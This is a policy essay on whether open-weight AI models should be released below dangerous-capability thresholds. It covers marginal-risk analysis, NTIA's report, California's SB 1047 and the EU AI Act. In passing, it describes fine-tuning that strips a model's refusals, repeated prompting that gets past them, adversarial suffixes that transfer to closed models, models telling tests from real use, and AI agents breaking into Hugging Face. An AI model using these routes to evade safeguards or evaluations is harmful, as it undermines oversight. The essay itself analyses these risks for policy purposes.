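# Safety advocates' support for open-weight AI models below dangerous capability thresholds

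## What it means to support open weights conditionally

Conditional openness is the view that AI developers may publish their models for anyone to download unless the models have dangerous capabilities. Many people who want strict rules for advanced AI hold some form of it. They differ on how dangerous a capability has to be, who should check for it, and whether to welcome open releases or just tolerate them. Advocates of open models often distrust the position because they suspect any such threshold will end up protecting the largest AI companies. Some people who work on AI safety also object to it, a few because they find it too strict and others because they find it too lax.

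### Weights and access

A large AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes them as parameters that a model learns during training and that allow it to turn inputs into outputs. Training is the expensive part, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model on their own hardware without repeating that spending. They can also fine-tune it, which means briefly training it further on new examples to change how it behaves.

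Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of how much access developers give to their models. At one end, a company keeps a model to itself, as Google did with Flamingo. Next are models that people can use only through an app, such as Midjourney's image generator, followed by models that outside software can query through a programming interface, such as Claude 4. Customers can also fine-tune some models, such as GPT-5, through the developer's own service. All of these count as closed because the weights never leave the developer's control. Further along the scale are models such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, whose weights anyone can download.

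People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with its code and a licence that puts few demands on users, whereas most developers of open-weight models withhold the training data and training code. Outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) classifies Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM as open weights, and reserves "open source" for projects such as EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo, which include the data and code. The weights matter most for questions of misuse because, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out, they are what a person needs to repurpose a model. Licence terms do little to prevent this. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models although Meta's licence forbade it.

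Open weights have uses that closed access cannot match. A hospital or law firm can run the model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, and no provider can later change or retire the version it depends on. Developers can adapt a model to a minority language that no large company serves. Some safety research is impossible without the weights. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Hugging Face had to analyse the attack with an open model because questions about it set off the security filters on closed ones.

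### What a developer gives up at release

The company behind a closed model can monitor how people use it. Anthropic, for instance, automatically screens requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. The company can also quickly fix a weakness for every user at once, or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes these options as "lost permanently" once the weights are public.

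A request filter is a separate program that runs on the company's servers, between the user and the model, so a person who runs the weights at home can leave it out. Trained refusals are harder to get rid of because they are part of the weights, but fine-tuning removes them. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that existing fine-tuning methods for making a model resist tampering can be undone in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need fine-tuning. When AISI tested the hacking ability of DeepSeek V4-Pro, the testers got past the model's occasional refusals by asking again a few times. Özcan and colleagues note that users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident while fine-tuning it for something harmless.

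A developer also can't take back a release. Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model from their sites, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person will find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. A developer who discovers a flaw can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. So a company that misjudges a model has a chance to correct the mistake after launch if the model is closed, but mostly not if its weights are open. This is the main reason safety advocates who are relaxed about most software want to treat the most capable open models differently.

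Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, and this safeguard stays at least partly in place when the weights are released. Refusals leave dangerous knowledge in the model, whereas filtering aims to keep most of it out. In joint research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, AISI found that filtering was more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. Filtering data at the scale of the web is error-prone, though, and can lower the quality of what remains. *Media Monitor* also mentions a recent preprint that found no current approach able to withstand every tampering attack.

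### Dangerous capability thresholds

A dangerous capability threshold is a stated level of ability above which a developer or a law requires extra precautions. Several AI companies have set such thresholds for their own models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, has two levels, High and Critical. It concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

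For biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold when it gives novices (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help toward making known biological or chemical threats. The help must go beyond what they could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, so a model that repeats textbook material does not qualify. A model reaches the Critical threshold when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can engineer or synthesize a biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to equipment.

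In cybersecurity, High means that a model removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks. It might do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is at Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and execute new attack strategies given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, reports that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model then in preparation. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

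Whether OpenAI may release a model depends on its safeguards as well as its risk rating. A model rated High must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and one rated Critical must also have them during development. These requirements assume that safeguards stay in place, which is true of a closed model but largely false of an open-weight one.

### The rule and its open parameters

Under conditional openness, a developer may release a model's weights if the model would stay below the dangerous capability threshold even after a capable attacker modified it.

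Whether a model is below the threshold depends on what it can do after someone modifies it. Suppose a model refuses every question about pathogens. As released, it would pass an ordinary test and be no help to an attacker. It is still above the threshold if a few hours of fine-tuning turn it into a useful laboratory adviser for a novice. If the same fine-tuning produces confident nonsense, because the model never learned any useful virology, it is below. AISI calls this kind of worst-case testing a crucial step for open-weight releases, and recommends giving auditors full access to the model so that they can attempt the modifications themselves. CSET observed early in the debate that some people who favour opening today's models may oppose opening future ones. They may be applying the same test to both, even though their positions can look inconsistent from outside.

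People who accept the rule can still disagree about which capabilities count, who measures them, and what happens to a model above the line.

OpenAI tracks only a few capabilities, namely biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. It keeps nuclear and radiological threats on a secondary list for further study. It has no threshold for scams, disinformation or non-consensual deepfakes, all of which CSET counts among the risks of open models, so a rule that uses OpenAI's list offers little to someone who worries mainly about those harms. The result also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021. Others would assess marginal risk by comparing it with whatever is already available on the day of release, which usually gives a more permissive answer.

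Developers do most of the measurement themselves. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Other companies do less. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when to open a model, so one company can release, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous. They criticise Meta for releasing its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Government testers do not always evaluate a model before its release. In July 2026, AISI planned to test Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 once its weights were public, too late for the results to stop the release.

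The tests can underestimate a model's capabilities, whoever runs them. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated open models because its staff made no special effort to draw out their full ability. Bengio and colleagues say models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so evaluators can miss a dangerous capability. A finding that a model is below the threshold is therefore less certain than it seems, and if the finding is wrong, open weights can't be recalled after release.

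If a model exceeds the dangerous capability threshold, its developer could keep the weights private for good, or remove the dangerous knowledge and test again. It could also begin with closed access and widen it as evidence of safety comes in, an approach called staged release that many experts favour, according to *Media Monitor*. Some safety advocates would leave the choice to companies, and others want a law. One problem with a law is that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. He argues that an American ban would leave the world with more dangerous models in circulation. He proposes that Washington instead pay American developers to build safer open models, by promising in advance tens of billions of dollars to those who meet set criteria for performance and safety.

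### The dispute over power

Critics of AI safety rules have long argued that they would leave advanced AI to a few companies and governments. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher quoted by CSET, charged that lobbyists for some large companies were talking up the dangers so that governments would require licences, which would hold back open-source competitors. The complaint grew sharper in 2026. Bedor (2026), in *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*, says the leading laboratories want to be gatekeepers and "toll collectors". In the *Journal of Democracy*, *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* presents open models as the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarian governments, and accuses the top AI companies of trying to stop them. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy institute, shares part of this concern. She told MIT Technology Review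 that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power.

Supporters of conditional openness can answer that nobody needs a company's permission to run, study or alter a model below the threshold, and that the restrictions apply only to the few models that could help kill thousands of people. This is a real concession, because it rules out a general licensing regime for open models and bans based only on a model's country of origin.

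Conditional support still leaves much of the critics' complaint unanswered, because a threshold restricts open-weight developers more than closed ones. When Astra reached the Critical level, OpenAI prepared to release it with stronger safeguards. An open-weight developer whose model reached the same level could not keep such safeguards in place after release, so the rule would bar it from publishing the weights. Above the threshold, the public can therefore use powerful AI only through companies that can monitor users and cut them off, which is the arrangement the critics fear. The irreversibility of releasing weights explains this better than commercial self-interest does, but the result is the same either way. The effect will probably grow, too. If the threshold stays fixed while the best models improve, the permitted open models will fall further behind. How far conditional support meets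 the critics' concerns therefore depends on where the threshold is set and whether it ever moves.

### Three strengths of support

When a safety advocate declares support for open models below the line, the statement can mean quite different things.

The strongest form of support is to endorse a release as good for the world. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a company that sells access to closed models, takes this view of open models without dangerous capabilities in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). He calls them "a public good" that is free apart from the computing power needed to run it.

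Non-opposition means declining to fight a release without claiming that it does any good, often because the person sees the danger elsewhere. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) wants governments to stop the development of frontier AI altogether. danielms worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors until nobody can contain them. Current open-weight models cannot start that process, danielms argues, so stopping it does not require banning them. danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models.

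Supporting a model's release only after it passes a test puts the burden of proof on the developer. Özcan and colleagues say developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate its risks, and that the absence of known harm is not enough.

One person can hold more than one of these positions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight...* that Amodei endorses harmless open models and also wants mandatory safety testing. The positions differ most clearly when nobody has evaluated a model, as when an unfamiliar laboratory uploads a strong new system with no safety report. Someone who accepts releases only after testing would object at once, whatever the model can do. Someone whose support amounts to non-opposition would object only if evidence of danger appeared. Someone who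 endorses models without dangerous capabilities could not yet endorse this one, because no one has checked whether it has them.

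## The 2023 proposals and the marginal-risk standard

In July 2023 Meta published the weights of Llama 2, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept the weights of GPT-4 and Claude 2 private and provided access through their own interfaces. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that the decision to release a model's weights should depend on what the model can do. Foundation models are general-purpose systems that developers adapt to many tasks. The paper is an early and detailed case for conditional openness. Many of its authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

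### Which models to withhold

Seger and colleagues focused on models that perform well across a broad range of mental tasks, often as well as a person or better. They expected some of these to be too dangerous to publish, such as models that could materially help someone develop biological or chemical weapons, enable successful cyberattacks on critical national infrastructure, or make manipulation and persuasion highly effective.

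The authors thought that even when a model had a dangerous ability, its developer should weigh the possible harm against the benefits of release. They wanted such models kept closed "at least initially", with the decision reconsidered later because better defences might make the same model safe to publish.

They had no such objection to the models of 2023. In a footnote, they say they do not claim that existing models are already too risky, and they decline to predict how risky the next generation will be. Elsewhere they call it prudent to assume that the next generation could be dangerous enough. This advice to prepare early was based partly on a report from Anthropic. After testing with biosecurity experts, the company had said that its models' effect on biological misuse was probably small but could become real in two or three years. That forecast held up fairly well. Bengio and colleagues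 report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons.

The authors also avoided the popular term "frontier model" because the frontier moves, so a model can fall behind it and still be dangerous. Their threshold is therefore a level of ability, regardless of whether better models exist.

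In a survey of the debate written before the US government had taken a position, CSET quoted this paper under the heading "In Opposition to Opening Models". The quoted sentence begins with the concession that open-sourcing had brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI, and the paper's conclusion describes it as a valuable practice in most cases. CSET itself warned that sorting people into two camps oversimplified the debate.

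Supporters of open software answer such warnings with a good argument, that publication helps defenders more than attackers. Seger and colleagues tested it using a set of questions from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe: whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, how many people will work on defences, whether good fixes exist, and whether those fixes will spread. With ordinary software, the answers mostly favour publishing, because attackers tend to find the flaws regardless, and a patch usually solves the problem and reaches users automatically. A flaw in an AI model may have no clean fix, since nobody fully understands how the model works inside. Users may also refuse a safety update because it removes something they liked. Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that publishing more capable models would favour attackers.

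### What they offered instead of release

Much of the paper describes other ways to get the benefits of openness. In its version of staged release, a developer offers larger and larger models through an interface and watches how people use each one. If the developer has to keep adding safeguards between stages, that is a strong sign that open weights would lead to misuse. Outside researchers could download the weights after vetting, or use a research interface that lets them fine-tune the model without possessing it. Independent auditors would test models before release, and members of the public could earn bounties for reporting safety failures.

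The paper acknowledged weaknesses in these substitutes. Meta had limited the original LLaMA to approved researchers, but its weights leaked within about a week. Developers may favour friendly auditors and steer research through the permissions they grant. An OpenAI trial of safety bounties drew more than 1,500 submissions but seemed to find little that OpenAI's own testers had missed.

Seger and colleagues argued that publishing weights does less to counter concentrated power than its supporters hope. Outsiders gain a real say in how people adapt a model and what they build on it, but much less influence over the most advanced research, which in 2023 already cost $10–100 million in computing per model. The original developer can also absorb outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire from the community that made them. To spread control over major decisions, the authors suggested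 citizens' assemblies, oversight boards with publicly chosen members, and a special share, held in trust for the public, that could outvote all the others.

These ideas address who governs AI companies, but they do little for someone who wants to use a powerful model without asking permission. Each also needs a company or a government to accept it and keep to it. The paper acknowledged that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage, and said that people should take this concern seriously. It still called for governments to enforce risk assessment where the stakes were high enough, through liability law, fines or licensing, the last of which Andrew Ng and other critics feared.

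### Six steps for measuring added risk

The other side of the debate asked for better evidence. In December 2023 a group centred on Stanford University published a policy brief. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, the brief urged people to judge open models by their marginal risk relative to closed models or existing technologies. Two months later Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned that advice into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Its 25 authors included staff of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models, and many academics.

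Their procedure has six steps, which someone worried about scam emails might follow like this:

1. Identify the threat. Say who would send the emails and how they would use the model. A lone criminal has different resources from a state.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models. Criminals were sending scam emails long before they had AI.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and warnings built into operating systems.
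4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. If a filter catches scam emails whoever wrote them, a better writing tool may add little.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against whatever risk is new, perhaps with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies, one for each commonly discussed kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in all but one, a study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A study of biological weapons lacked a comparison with what people could already find on the internet. The cybersecurity part of the paper by Seger and colleagues also scored poorly because it discussed malware in broad terms, without saying who the attackers were or how common such attacks already were, and offered no evidence that open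 models had contributed to any.

The reviewers said that an incomplete analysis was insufficient to demonstrate added risk but not necessarily flawed, and they had not shown that the risk was low. The 2023 paper was also mostly about models that did not exist yet, so nobody could have produced incident data for them.

The paper examined two threats and reached opposite conclusions. It judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated discovery of software flaws. Attackers already had free tools, its authors knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open model, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. The paper found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and the result was much easier to use than Photoshop. Many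 of these models could run on a phone or laptop, so its authors thought it generally infeasible to stop them spreading. They recommended targeting the fine-tuned versions and the sites that distribute the images.

This is awkward for conditional openness because OpenAI's dangerous capability thresholds leave out sexual deepfakes, among other harms. A rule aimed at mass casualties would have allowed the releases for which the 2024 evidence of added harm was strongest. Supporters of the rule can say that they are guarding against rarer and much larger disasters, but they then need to defend the forecast that this argument relies on.

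The cybersecurity finding now looks outdated. It rested on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By September 2026 OpenAI had concluded that Astra, a closed model, met its Critical threshold for hacking. The six steps would still work for assessing an open model that capable, but the answers from early 2024 would not predict the result.

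Kapoor and colleagues listed limits of their procedure. It gives no way to weigh added risk against the benefits of a release, so it is not enough on its own to determine whether to publish. It covers only threats that people have already thought of. Kapoor and colleagues also set aside the possibility of AI systems escaping human control, which is the main worry of some safety advocates.

### How the answer depends on the baseline

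Marginal risk is a difference between two expected harms. If B is everything people can already use, then

marginal risk = E[harm | B and the new model] − E[harm | B]

where E means the expected value, an average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The first term includes harm that would have happened anyway, and the subtraction removes it. Absolute risk is the total harm that a model can contribute to, with no subtraction for what people could have done without it.

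The difficulty is in choosing the baseline, B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain kind of attack causes 100 units of expected harm a year when attackers have only web search. Closed models raise this to 115, because their safeguards sometimes fail, and the open models already in circulation raise it to 130. A new open model is slightly better than all of them and brings the total to 132. Attackers who have the new model no longer need the older tools, so the total after its release is 132 whichever baseline an assessor chooses.

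| Baseline | Expected harm without the release | Expected harm with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 100 | 132 | 32 |
| Web search and closed models | 115 | 132 | 17 |
| The same plus earlier open models | 130 | 132 | 2 |

A regulator who tolerates an increase of up to 15% would reject this model if the baseline is web search. The model would narrowly pass if the baseline is closed models, with an increase of 14.8%, and easily pass if it is earlier open models, with an increase of 1.5%. Assessors could reach these different results even if they agreed about everything the model can do.

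The closed-model baseline also depends on how well the safeguards on closed models work. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed release is safe, since users can sometimes trick those models or fine-tune the refusals away. The more often that happens, the less an open release adds to the risk. But an open release can also make closed models more dangerous, which an assessor would miss by treating the harm from closed models as fixed. Seger and colleagues described how researchers used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that, when added to a forbidden request, made the models comply. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

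Developers have made such comparisons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how OpenAI, for example, compared its gpt-oss model with its own closed model and with rival open models. Most evaluations still lack such a systematic comparison, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

### The US decision to monitor

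The marginal-risk standard soon reached the US government. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, conducted the study and received 332 public comments. Commenters generally agreed that marginal risk was the right approach. NTIA published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in 2024.

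NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. It had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models. For decisions about restricting future releases, it also had to exceed the risk from weights already published, so the baseline moves with every release. NTIA reasoned that restrictions work best on models that nobody has released yet.

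The agency recommended against restricting open weights at that time. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It stated that no model available in mid-2024, open or closed, gave more help with biological or other weapons of mass destruction than sources on the internet did.

Lack of evidence was only one of NTIA's reasons for not recommending a ban. A ban would have made evidence harder to gather, since outside researchers learn about these systems by working with the weights. It could also have slowed research on safety and bias, and driven talent and investment to more permissive countries. Foreign developers could have kept publishing weights regardless of U.S. policy. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software. In a July 30 fact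 sheet, NTIA (2024) presented the outcome as support for making powerful models widely available.

The agency nonetheless opposed a hands-off policy, which it argued would leave officials unable to understand new risks or prepare for them. NTIA's *Recommendations* proposed that officials monitor risks by keeping a list of possible dangers, each with warning signs, a threshold for each sign, and possible responses. If a threshold was crossed and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, the government should consider action, which could include limits on publishing weights. The agency accepted conditional openness in principle, but held that no model had yet met the condition for restrictions.

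NTIA acknowledged that, under the plan, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had released the dangerous model. It proposed watching closed models, because open ones were likely to match them within months or years. The agency called this interval, also known as the open-closed lag, the "policymaking runway". If a closed model crosses a threshold, officials have roughly that long to decide what to do about open ones. The agency also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, so the case for waiting depended partly on an institution that did not yet exist.

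### Small increases that add up

If a regulator assesses only the risk that each new model adds, the total risk can still grow a lot. Suppose that ten open models come out one after another, and each raises the remaining risk by 10%. If the regulator allows increases of up to 15%, all ten would be approved, but the total risk would end up at 1.1 to the tenth power, or about 2.6 times its starting level. It would have doubled by the eighth release. Each model would also add more risk than the one before. If the risk begins at 100 units, the first model adds 10 units and the tenth adds almost 24, although both count as a 10% increase.

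This happens because the baseline moves with each release. If the regulator compared every model with the world before the first release, the second model would already fail, because the total would be 21% above the starting level. OpenAI's baseline for biology is fixed at 2021.

Bengio and colleagues present marginal risk as one approach to judging open releases, but warn that small increases can compound into a substantial rise in total risk even when each one looks acceptable. Their writing group included Seger, Kapoor and Bommasani, who between them had worked on both earlier papers. Bengio and colleagues add that it is hard to estimate how a release will change risk, because so much depends on what happens afterwards. This makes accumulation harder to detect. An evaluation that is uncertain by 20% either way can't reliably detect a 10% increase, so ten in a row could go unnoticed.

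The example assumes that the increases are real and that nothing offsets them. In the months or years between releases, defenders may patch software and companies that sell DNA may screen orders more carefully. If defences cut the risk by 9% after every release, the total risk would hardly change. Whether defences improve that fast is an empirical question, and the answer could well differ between hacking and biology.

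Grading models against the current frontier has the same problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and only light measures for those well below. This saves effort and makes sense when the best closed models are harmless, but once they are dangerous, an open model well behind them can still help with a serious attack. Seger and colleagues refused to define their threshold by the frontier for this reason.

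Measuring absolute risk, or using a fixed baseline, would prevent the accumulation. Defenders of the marginal standard reply that it would also block releases that add no risk. If thousands of people have already downloaded a dangerous model, blocking a second developer's model with the same abilities would deprive hospitals and researchers of a useful alternative without taking anything away from an attacker. NTIA valued the marginal approach because it guards against rules that treat open models more strictly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

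The agency added, however, that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. A second model may be cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune, which could put the same ability within reach of more people. Timing is also a problem if two developers hold equally dangerous, unreleased models and each expects the other to publish. Each can truthfully say that its own release would add almost no danger beyond the other's. If both publish for that reason, the public faces a danger that neither developer counted as its own. An absolute limit would stop both releases if it applied to both developers, but it would prevent very little harm if it applied to only one, because the other would still publish.

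## Two attempts to write the line into law: California's SB 1047 and the EU AI Act

While NTIA was advising the federal government to watch and wait, lawmakers in California and Europe were writing conditional openness into law. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed the California legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The EU's AI Act became law, and its rules for general-purpose models now apply. Both texts start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

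### How SB 1047 was meant to work

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Before training a covered model, the developer had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft, and be able to shut it down. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. Critical harms included mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage.

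The bill prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a modified version of it, would cause or materially enable such a harm. Developers therefore had to run tests based on a model's compute, but whether they could publish it depended on the danger they found. They also had to test for what might happen after release, including someone removing the safeguards, so the bill came close to requiring worst-case testing.

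In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) said he was following the marginal-risk approach of researchers at Stanford and Princeton. The bill therefore excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Unlike NTIA's proposal, it did not compare a new model with open models already in circulation.

### Shutdown and modified versions

One of the two duties that open-weight developers particularly objected to was the shutdown requirement, which critics called a "kill switch". Lofgren (2024), a Democratic member of Congress from California, warned that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession, for example through an open release. The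 bill's final text supports him, since the requirement covers only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". That limit also left the bill with no way to stop a dangerous open model after release.

The second complaint, about responsibility for other people's modifications, was harder to answer. In a joint letter, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) compared an open-weight developer to the maker of a word processor, who cannot promise that nobody will use the software to write a ransom note. Andrew Ng's *Blenders versus bombs* similarly argued that no known defence could prevent fine-tuning from stripping out a model's safety training.

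Wiener amended the bill several times in response. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, describes the last major round on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. These were the main changes that affected open models:

| Subject | Earlier in 2024 | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | 10^26 operations, or similar capabilities | 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million |
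| Shutdown | Any covered model, on a literal reading | Only models the developer controls |
| When a fine-tuner takes on the developer's duties | 3×10^25 operations | 3×10^25 operations and a cost above $10 million |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Responsibility for harm | Harm the model caused or enabled | Harm it caused or "materially enabled" |

The $10 million rule protected hobbyists and small companies that adapt open models. Encode Justice, another of the bill's sponsors, replied to critics in *Setting the Record Straight*. In it, Gandhi said the rule also protected the original developer, because responsibility would pass to anyone who spent more than that on fine-tuning. But removing a model's refusals can take only minutes and costs far less than $10 million, so the original developer would have remained responsible for the modifications that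 most worried open-weight developers.

The drafting of this part was also muddled. Read literally, the final definition of a derivative left out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million. Developers would still have had to assess the danger of such fine-tuning before release, so it is unclear how much the omission would have helped them in court.

Some safety advocates thought Wiener had conceded too much. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, pointed out that a developer can easily add precautions that are trivial to undo, and argued that accepting these would be much like having no rules for open models. If a court decided that training an open model to refuse harmful requests was "reasonable care", the duty would do little to prevent misuse. But if it required safeguards that survive fine-tuning, a developer with a dangerous model might have no lawful way to publish it.

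### The claim that nearly all open models were exempt

Wiener wrote that almost all developers of open models and applications would face "literally no requirements at all". He was right about how few developers the bill would cover. Very few organisations can spend $100 million on one training run, and the bill imposed no requirements on people who downloaded a model and made small changes.

Critics were more concerned about the few developers who were not exempt. R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but called it a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open AI near the frontier. Lofgren argued that this phase-out could also hurt exempt companies. Small firms have advanced models because large firms give them away, so if Meta stopped publishing weights to avoid liability, a startup would lose its model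 even though the law placed no requirements on it.

In a second letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) welcomed the amendments but said that the bill still gave developers a reason to keep their best models closed. The sponsors had offered reassurance that only a few major firms would have to comply, but Lofgren and Eshoo argued that those firms could then shape the rules to protect their own position. This is a specific form of the concentration-of-power complaint, and an exemption for small developers does not address it.

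The two members of Congress also argued that the bill would do little for safety, because someone could publish a dangerous model in another state and Californians could download it. Gandhi replied that the law would apply to every company doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered. The law would therefore have covered Meta, but not a foreign laboratory that did no business in the state.

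Fear of liability was probably a bigger threat to open releases than the cost of testing. The bill would have let the state seek damages and, for a first violation, a fine of up to 10% of the model's training compute cost, or $10 million for a model that cost $100 million. The August amendments limited this to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer whose model had no dangerous capabilities would still have faced paperwork and annual audits, but would have had a good defence. The bill never took effect, so it is unknown whether that would have reassured Meta's lawyers.

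In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested another approach, which was to regulate deployment, meaning the use of a model in a product or service, but not the publication of weights. He pointed out that rules on release hardly affect companies such as OpenAI and Google, which rarely publish their main models. His proposal would fully protect open developers, and it could work for harms caused by ordinary businesses. It offers much less protection against someone who downloads a model to build a weapon, since that person will not obey rules on deployment.

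### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the threshold. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not mention open models.

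Thezvi, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, doubted that this was the real reason, since Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a bill that covered smaller models. Whatever his motives, Newsom's argument is a problem for open-weight developers, because if regulators had to judge the actual risk of every model regardless of size, they would have to examine many of the small developers that SB 1047 left alone.

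According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments to California's next attempt, SB 53, kept a compute threshold but also required large developers to set their own capability thresholds and disclose when a model exceeded them. Developers would have to say whether they could shut down a model under their control, but would not need to have that ability. SB 53 became law in 2025.

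### The European exemption for open models

The AI Act partially exempts open models. Developers of general-purpose models must normally write technical documentation for regulators and supply information to companies that build on the model. Article 53(2), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 53.2*, waives both duties if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if the developer publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. Foreign developers of such models do not have to appoint a representative in the EU, according to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*. All developers of open models must still comply with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content.

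Publishing the weights is therefore not enough to qualify. A model whose licence forbids certain uses could fail the test, even if it is harmless and anyone can download it.

A developer also loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk". Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* explains that the Act presumes this when training uses more than 10^25 operations in total, a tenth of California's figure. inno3's *Open source and AI* explains that the Commission, the EU's executive, can set aside the presumption for a particular model or classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

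An open-weight developer above the line must notify the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, and take on documentation duties from which it would otherwise be exempt. It must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties fit open models poorly, because a developer cannot watch for incidents on other people's computers and protecting weights from theft has little purpose once anyone can download them. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice recognises the first problem and encourages open developers to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning users.

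These duties do not prohibit a developer from publishing the weights of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Act is less strict here than SB 1047, which would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Since August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to use its power to intervene against individual models.

### Enforcement in 2026 and the models above the line

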